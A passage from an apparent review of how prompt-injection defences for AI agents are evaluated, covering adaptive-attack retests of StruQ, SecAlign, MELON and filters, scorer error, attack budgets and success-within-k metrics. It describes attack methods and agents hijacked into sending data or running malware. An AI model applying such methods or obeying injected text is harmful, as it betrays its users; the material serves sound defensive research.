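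StruQ and SecAlign are trained defences, which fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in its data. Their developers had reported scores near zero for handwritten attacks, and 0.04 and 0 for optimised ones. The table lists the retest results for OpenPromptInjection first and MMLU-PI second. Utility is the average score on the user's own tasks.

| Model | Utility | Handwritten attack | Existing optimised attack | Attack optimised for the defence |
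|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The same model with StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The same model with SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences worked well against the handwritten attack but largely failed against the optimised ones, though SecAlign kept some of its effect on OpenPromptInjection. Testing with only the handwritten attack would therefore have overstated how well they work. Both defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and which did less harm depends on the measure. When a judge compared the defended models with the undefended one, SecAlign's answers won 36% of the time and StruQ's 22%, but StruQ did slightly better on tasks with known answers.

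The optimised attacks need a lot of computation, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from MMLU-PI. The 0.72 for SecAlign therefore represents about 18 cases. These attacks also required the model's weights, which a stranger emailing a commercial assistant normally doesn't have. Neither limitation applies to their result for the fifth defence, OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to give the developer's instructions priority over injected ones. They tested it in GPT-4o-mini using only the handwritten attack. The model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks and 0.71 and 0.73 on the user's, so it did both about equally well. Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar reversal for twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates until someone tested them with adaptive attacks.

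### When the scorer is wrong

Many tests use an error-prone scorer, such as a search for certain phrases or a language model acting as judge. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a testing tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical scorer that recognises 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 30% of failed attacks. The true success rate is 5%, so 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The scorer flags 45 of those, along with 285 of the 950 failures. The tester therefore reports 330 successes, a rate of 33%, but only 45 of them, about 14%, are real.

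If the tester knows the scorer's error rates, he can recover the true rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the two:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05

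This correction is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed, because scoring errors then account for nearly all of the reported rate. If the scorer's false-positive rate were 28% instead of 30%, the corrected success rate would be about 8%. At 32%, it would be less than 2%. Even if the error rates were known exactly, chance variation in 1,000 attempts would leave the estimate uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The tester also has to estimate the error rates by having people check a sample of runs from the agent and attacks under test.

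A second judge that examines only the flagged attempts can filter out false successes. In the example of Noumi and colleagues, it confirms 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones. About 38 real successes and 29 false ones remain, so 57% of the reported successes are now real. This calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent. Judges that use the same language model with different prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little.

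Some runs can't be scored because a call returns an error or a provider's filter cuts off the output. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record these runs as failed attacks. They expect this to hide successful attacks disproportionately, since a filter is most likely to cut off the output when an attack is working. They recommend putting these runs in a separate category.

Zhan and colleagues instead exclude invalid outputs from their main attack success rate, but also publish a rate over all outputs. If an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 50 are invalid and 12 are successful attacks, its rate is 24% over valid outputs and 12% over all outputs. Counting all outputs can therefore make an agent that often produces invalid ones look twice as secure.

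### Checking the state

AgentDojo's checks on the environment avoid most of these errors. Suppose the email assistant tells its user, "This message asks me to send your calendar to an outside address, and I have not done so." A phrase search may count this as a successful attack because the attacker's address appears in the reply. A program that checks the outbox finds no message and records that the attack failed. It also detects a successful attack when the agent sends the calendar and never mentions it. Injected instructions cannot manipulate the program's verdict.

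However, a check on the state covers only effects that the simulation records. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses an unauthorised refund but discloses protected customer data in its reply. The refund log does not show the leak. The benchmark therefore combines programs that inspect the state with a language model, GPT-4o, that checks what the agent said, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check. This catches the leak, but it reintroduces a scorer that can err and that reads text an attacker may have influenced.

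An attacker may also want only to change the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing whose hidden instructions make the agent recommend that hotel. The agent calls the same tools as usual and changes nothing that it shouldn't, so only a check written for that recommendation would detect the attack. A program that examines only the final state will also miss effects that the agent has since undone, such as making a private file public for a minute. The attack success rate counts only the harms that the benchmark's designers thought of in advance.

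### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates, such as one vendor's 4% with another's 9%, often cannot support the conclusion that one system is safer. They write mainly about jailbreaks but intend the argument to apply to red-teaming more generally. In their account, an attack success rate estimates a probability that has meaning only once someone has specified what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources.

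They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

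Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. They generated only one response per request for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness may therefore have come from repeated tries.

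AgentDojo results can also vary with the attack text and what the attacker knows. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four attack texts, and using the best one for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points over using the best single text throughout. Their attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it named neither the user nor the model, in 47.7% when it named both correctly, and in about 23% when it got either name wrong. A defence tested against a badly informed attacker could therefore seem to halve the success rate even if it had no effect.

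The overall average also depends on how many cases each environment contributes, because attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases and far less often elsewhere. When the project added office tasks, the average covered a different set of attacks, even for an unchanged agent. Two AgentDojo scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same version and the same attack.

A single fixed attack can also exaggerate the difference between two models. On InjecAgent's basic cases, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of valid runs with GPT-4 and 11.4% with Claude 2. When Zhan and colleagues added one well-known attack phrase to every case, the rate rose to 47.0% for GPT-4 but fell to 3.4% for Claude 2. GPT-4's rate was then nearly fourteen times Claude 2's, but an attacker who noticed that the phrase made attacks on Claude 2 less successful would leave it out.

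A measurement can be invalid because the test items are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a jailbreak study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Useful answers to the harmless requests therefore raised a model's attack success rate.

It can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. On system A, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On system B, it recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones, so the reported rate is 60%. System B appears clearly worse,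 although the two are equally safe. Real rankings have changed in this way. In results the paper cites from another team, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

A defence can itself cause this bias. If it makes the email assistant quote hostile emails in its warnings to the user, a phrase search will count more failed attacks as successes, and the defence will look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method. They also note that testers can rarely fix a bad comparison afterwards without detailed logs. None of this matters when the aim is only to show that an attack is possible, since one verified success is enough.

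### Scores in 2026

In a September 2026 study, Aleksandrov and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, ranging from lightweight to frontier. Their benchmark has 35 tasks in eight areas, including poisoned documents, false identities and leaks of customer records. The average attack success rate was 26.9% with no active user and 41.1% when a second language model played a user who talked to the agent over several turns and could sometimes act in the environment. On tasks about phishing campaigns, adding this simulated user raised the rate from 2.2% to 61.5%.

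Both averages are high, but they are not equivalent to AgentDojo's attack success rate. Aleksandrov and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the agent fails any check, and some checks require the agent to do something, so an agent that is merely incompetent may count as compromised. They also acknowledge that the two conditions differ in several ways, so the increase cannot be attributed to the user alone. The 1,960 runs in each condition provide less information than 1,960 independent runs would. Each task was repeated five times for each model, and the agents ran on deterministic settings, so the repeats without a user should be nearly identical.

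In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues measured an undefended attack success rate of 25.8% on AgentDojo for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. This is well below the 47.7% for GPT-4o in 2024, but it is poor evidence that the small model is more secure, because a weak agent fails at many of the attacker's tasks just as it fails at its user's. A buyer can't use this figure or the DUMA-Bench averages in place of a particular frontier agent's score in late 2026, and would need to see that score for the exact model, defence and benchmark version on offer.

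## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Unlike the designers of a fixed benchmark, a real attacker can read about a finished defence, buy a copy and practise against it. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only a few replaceable secrets, such as passwords and keys. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military cryptography, stated this principle in 1883. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it has to design a new defence if the old one fails once attackers understand it.

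The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this research. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, uses "defense-adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence and plans around it, and "iterative-adaptive" for one who keeps revising the attack after seeing how the system responds. Someone attacking the email assistant could study how its filter works, or could send a message, see what happens and send a better one. A test that allows only one kind of adaptation can miss attacks that the other would find.

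### The precedent of image classifiers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for adaptive tests to research on image classifiers. By 2014, researchers knew that an attacker could alter an image to make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams later published defences. Other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. Meaningful protection came only from generating new attacks against the model throughout its training, and it covered only the kinds of alteration used in those attacks.

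Simple programs could also find attacks on image classifiers with little computation, and far more reliably than a person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less dependable. One well-known method sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a piece of text only 20 tokens long. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

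### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published model-level defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They published the work in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because these plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues did run an adaptive test on Progent, whose rules can also be analysed using proofs.

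Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access to scores can send any input and see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. An attacker with output-only access sees only the finished text or the final verdict. At every level, they assume the attacker has a great deal of computing power.

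All their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to guide the next proposals. The four families of attack differ in how the proposals arise:

- Gradient methods use the model's weights to estimate which changes to the text would help. The team considers them unreliable for language models and used one against a single defence.
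- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. The attacking model gets five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each case, and training makes its more successful outputs more likely.
- Search methods have a language model revise earlier attempts, while another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. The team allowed up to 800 queries for each case.
- Human red-teamers write and revise the attacks themselves.

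For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to succeed. It then checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving the goal, as happened during the tests of StruQ.

Prompting defences, which change only the instructions around the outside text, gave very little protection. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The search attack succeeded in over 95% of cases against both. Against RPO, an optimised prompt that guards against jailbreaks, the gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases and the reinforcement learning attack in 98%.

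Defences that train the model did no better. Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign meant for agents, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack had a 100% success rate against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

The other six defences try to detect attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, while Data Sentinel and MELON rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker evaded it every time and got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

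MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as caused by the outside text. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON when the attacking model had no information about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the attacking model had a full description of MELON. A test without that description would have overstated MELON's protection against attackers who have read the paper about it.

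The team also measured the undefended models on AgentDojo. The table compares one of the benchmark's fixed attacks with the search attack on two models. The attack figures come from 80 cases, and the benign utility figures come from all of AgentDojo's user tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign utility |
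|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor could have added a useless product to that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it cut the agent's benign utility by nearly half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would resist even this well if they were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

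They also conclude that prompting defences do not improve on the undefended model. The figures for Gemini support this, but Spotlighting seems to have lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This drop may be a real benefit or due to chance, because the team ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot from run to run.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by these results. They mostly followed each developer's own test procedure, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers refers to harmful answers to a user's requests, while the 71% for PIGuard refers to hijacked tool calls. They aimed to show that the original evaluations were misleading, which only required breaking each defence under conditions its developers would recognise.

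### The human contest

The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge used a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants wrote the text to plant and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers ran challenges both with and without a defence and didn't tell participants which was which.

Participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario but the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

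The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defences, because it depends on who took part and how often people resubmitted a working attack in a shorter form, which the prizes rewarded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% without it, but this does not show that PromptGuard helps attackers. Against GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the published challenges, yet someone succeeded in every one of its scenarios.

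### Eight defences and an attacker with the weights

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result for attackers with white-box access. The team used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark to test eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and further training. After the team optimised the attacks for each defence, every attack success rate exceeded 50%. One trained detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the optimised attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

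The original attacks succeeded against the undefended agents in 56% of cases for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. Zhan and colleagues do not report how often the optimised attacks succeed with no defence, so their results prove that all eight defences can fail, but not that the defences contribute nothing. They also didn't measure benign utility. Their attacks, like Jia and colleagues' optimised attacks, require access to the weights of the models involved.

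### Learning from the defender's replies

An attacker can also improve without access to the model's weights. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses, while the defender began every round with no memory of the previous ones, like an email assistant that starts afresh with each message.

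| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The figures come from 945 contests. Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3–19.0% for the full 15 rounds in the abstract on the ICML website, but they have since revised that range. A test that stopped after one round would have made the three models look almost perfectly secure.

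The higher rates could be due only to more attempts. To check this, the team gave all attackers the same limit of 15 attempts in three scenarios, but gave only some of them a record of what had happened before. Attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none. In another experiment on three scenarios, giving the defender a memory reduced successful attacks from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54.

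Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. This helps to explain why a list of attacks collected on older models can make a newer model look secure. The experiments are limited as tests of agents because the models only produced structured text and had no working tools. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender also had just five contests.

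### What success and failure establish

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence stops a whole class of attacks, but not a weaker claim, such as that it halves the success rate of an attacker with 15 tries. Adaptive tests can measure such partial benefits too. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to prefer the original task over anything later that contradicted it, the attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. Successful attacks dropped from 13 of 45 to none in one scenario, but stayed at 18 of 45 in another, where the model had to protect a secret.

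A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. The defence may be strong, or the attacker may have been weak, badly informed or limited to too few attempts. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly a failed attack supports the defence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence had a flaw, and testers can present evidence about that likelihood.

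The most basic evidence that a defence works is that the same attack breaks the system when the defence is off. To test PIPETTE, their method for training agents to resist injections, He and colleagues ran the same kind of search as Nasr and colleagues on 40 AgentDojo cases, with up to 248 attempts per task. They compared PIPETTE with the original models and with two earlier trained defences.

| Model | Without added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
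|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | not tested | 4 of 40 |

The drop from 37 to 4 on GPT-OSS-20B is good evidence that PIPETTE stops this search. On Llama, the search succeeded in only seven cases without PIPETTE, so the drop to one is much weaker evidence. The five successes against Meta SecAlign, a rate of 12.5%, are weak evidence that it resists attack, because Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger version of it. They used a much stronger attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while He and colleagues used one with 4 billion parameters. The versions of Meta SecAlign and the test cases also differed, so the attacking model may not explain the whole gap.

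An attack that breaks the undefended system may still be poorly adapted to the defence. The threat model in *PIPETTE* assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but the attack searches in its experiment used standard instructions with no information about it. Such information made a difference of 19 percentage points for MELON, but its effect in the *PIPETTE* experiment is unknown.

A tester should also plot the success rate against the attacker's budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was after 15 rounds in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the final figure mostly reflects where the tester stopped. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but they expect several parallel runs to achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, because a single search can get stuck. A tester who stops while the curve is flat can also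 miss a sudden rise and wrongly report that the defence held. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly.

A result is more reliable when different attack methods agree, because any one method can miss weaknesses. He and colleagues' other search, which discards weak candidates early, succeeded against SecOPD in 6 of 40 cases, half as many as the search in the table. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs by pooling three attacking models as with the best one alone, though pooling also tripled the number of contests. When methods give different success rates, the highest is the relevant one, because a real attacker can choose the method. Low rates from several methods are weak evidence of security if the same model writes all the attacks. For this reason, Nasr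 and colleagues recommend adding human attackers and giving them the details of the defence, though the attackers in their own contest did not get those details.

### Thousands of attacks and one technique

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own agent, collect the attacks that work and train the agent to resist them. A vendor can then advertise that it has found and fixed thousands of successful attacks. He et al. tested whether collecting more attacks makes the agent more secure.

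The PIPETTE team ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 cases from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33% of the cases and produced 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith succeeded in 69% and produced 7,132. The team then trained copies of the model on each collection of successful attacks and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks absent from the training. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks worked. It also includes results for training on a third collection, made with PIPETTE's own attack tool.

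| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. He et al. suggest that PISmith and RL-Hammer each found a few techniques that worked and then kept rewording them. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy this measure with superficial changes. To measure coverage, *PIPETTE* instead has one language model describe how each attack works, reduces the descriptions to at most 32 recurring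 components, and has another model grade how well these components explain attacks from outside the collection. By this measure, RL-Hammer's coverage soon stopped growing, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after roughly the first fifth of the run. PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the known components do not explain, and its coverage ended well above that of the other two.

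The evidence that a bigger collection can be worse is weak. Three of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith amount to one or two cases. Even the largest difference, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten, according to a standard test for two independent samples. He and colleagues also chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots. They have not checked the grading model against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. The results do show that a count of successful attacks is a poor measure of security. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and it produced the most secure agents.

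*AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attack tool designed to find different techniques, argues that a test can overstate an agent's security if it leaves out a technique, even when the attacker adapts very well within the techniques he tries. The paper adds that the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 earns rewards for new techniques instead of new wordings. Zorz advises buyers to ask a vendor how many different techniques its tests include, how the agent performs against someone who can try hundreds of times, and what share of its ordinary work the agent still completes.

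### Whether unlimited budgets exaggerate the risk

Few real attackers have the advantages that these tests give the attacker. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails an assistant usually learns nothing unless the assistant replies, and the operator can block a sender after a dozen suspicious messages. On this view, a 90% success rate in the laboratory greatly overstates the danger to an ordinary user.

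Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. If a tester limits the attacker's resources, a defence may do well only because of that limit. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but that amount must be beyond current technology, rather than a day's work for a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

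This answers the objection for any claim that a defence stops a whole class of attacks. It doesn't tell a user how likely an attack is, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. But the successful attacks in their AgentDojo tests took few queries, with medians from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence. An attacker can make those queries on his own copy of a product, where nobody will block him, and then send only the text that worked. Jain and colleagues' replay results suggest that this text would often work again on the same model, though a victim's assistant may have different tools and settings.

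A vendor who expects weaker attackers can say so in the threat model, for example by claiming that the assistant withstands 50 emails from an attacker who never sees its replies. A tester can then check the claim under the same limits.

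## Repeated attempts and human red-teaming competitions

A stranger whose first email fails to hijack the assistant can send another. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 63%.

The attacker doesn't have to send many messages. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on the model's tests and risks published with it), Anthropic points out that one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If the text works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, it hijacks about 20 of them.

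### Success within k attempts

Success within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds, where a scenario is a user's task combined with an attacker's goal. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, then:

success within k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers can also estimate it directly from repeated runs. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times per model and reported the complement, which is the probability that the agent stays secure in all of k runs. If c of n runs were secure, their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only secure ones:

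C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent stays secure in four runs out of five. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only secure runs, so the agent's estimated chance of staying secure in two runs is C(4, 2)/C(5, 2), or 60%. The attacker's estimated chance of succeeding within two attempts is therefore 40%. Within five attempts it is 100%, because the only set of five includes the insecure run. An estimate for six attempts requires at least six runs.

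A stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, propose a measure of this kind for jailbreaks because a prompt that worked once often fails when repeated. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one well-known method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The whole drop came from randomness in the model that judged the responses, and it disappeared when they made the judge deterministic.

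The stricter measure, which requires every attempt to succeed, is useful for removing false successes and finding attacks that work reliably. It is the wrong measure for claiming that an agent is secure, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt on a scenario works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. Papers can report either figure as a success rate "at k = 10", but readers can tell which one is meant if they see results for several values of k, because the first rises as k grows and the second falls.

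### CAISI's experiments

In January 2025, CAISI published an early demonstration of repeated attacks on agents, using the Claude model from October 2024. CAISI's new attacks had already raised the success rate against this model from 11% to 81%. It developed them on AgentDojo's office tasks, but they also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

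To test repetition, CAISI chose five attacker goals that varied widely in severity. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. Others included downloading and running a malicious program, and stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The attacks stayed the same, so the increase came from the randomness of the model's output.

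If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have had a much smaller chance than others. CAISI found that success rates on a single attempt differed greatly between goals, with a high rate for the malicious program and a low one for file theft. It recommends reporting each goal separately, because a rare theft of all the user's files can matter more than frequent harmless emails.

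AgentDojo and many other test suites scored a single attempt at the time, and CAISI's result was a good reason to stop relying on single-attempt scores.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The security company Gray Swan collected attacks on a much larger scale in its Agent Red Teaming (ART) Arena. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, thousands of expert red-teamers refined attacks there against frontier models. They tried to extract confidential information, give the agent a competing objective, and make it produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. Gray Swan then selected attacks that had worked on several models and replayed them against newer ones.

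On this benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives the same 63%, and 87.8% for GPT-5.1. Anthropic's card has one chart for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised all the success rates. Whether a figure applies to hostile emails therefore depends on which chart it comes from.

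With independent attempts and a 4.7% chance in every scenario, the rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported figures are lower, especially the last one. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success probability pᵢ, and there are N scenarios, then:

success within k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

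For the same average chance per attempt, this is lower than the equal-chance figure when k is above one, unless all the pᵢ are equal. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, where further attempts add nothing, while attempts on the hard ones keep failing. The table compares the reported figures with the equal-chance formula and with two invented mixtures of scenarios.

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% chance in every scenario | 7.8% chance in 60% of scenarios, 0.08% in the rest | 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest |
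|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | not reported | nearly 100% | 82.0% | 63.0% |

Both mixtures match the reported figures to within about half a percentage point, but they imply very different success rates at 1,000 attempts. Under one, the attacker eventually breaks every scenario, while under the other, more than a third of scenarios can never be broken. Results from up to 100 attempts can't distinguish a 0.08% chance of success per attempt from zero, so a buyer can't use them to predict what a more patient attacker would achieve.

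The curve also can't show that uneven scenarios are the only reason it flattens. If many of the replayed attacks were variants of one another, an agent that resisted one would probably resist the next, which would flatten the curve too.

### Attempts that learn from one another

The formula above assumes that every attempt on a scenario has the same chance of success. This is reasonable when a tester repeats one text, as CAISI did, and the agent starts afresh each time. It is roughly right for attacks drawn at random from a large collection, but wrong when an attacker reads the agent's replies and revises the text.

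For that attacker, let hᵢ(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds on scenario i after all the earlier ones have failed. Then:

success within k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − hᵢ(1)) × (1 − hᵢ(2)) × … × (1 − hᵢ(k))]

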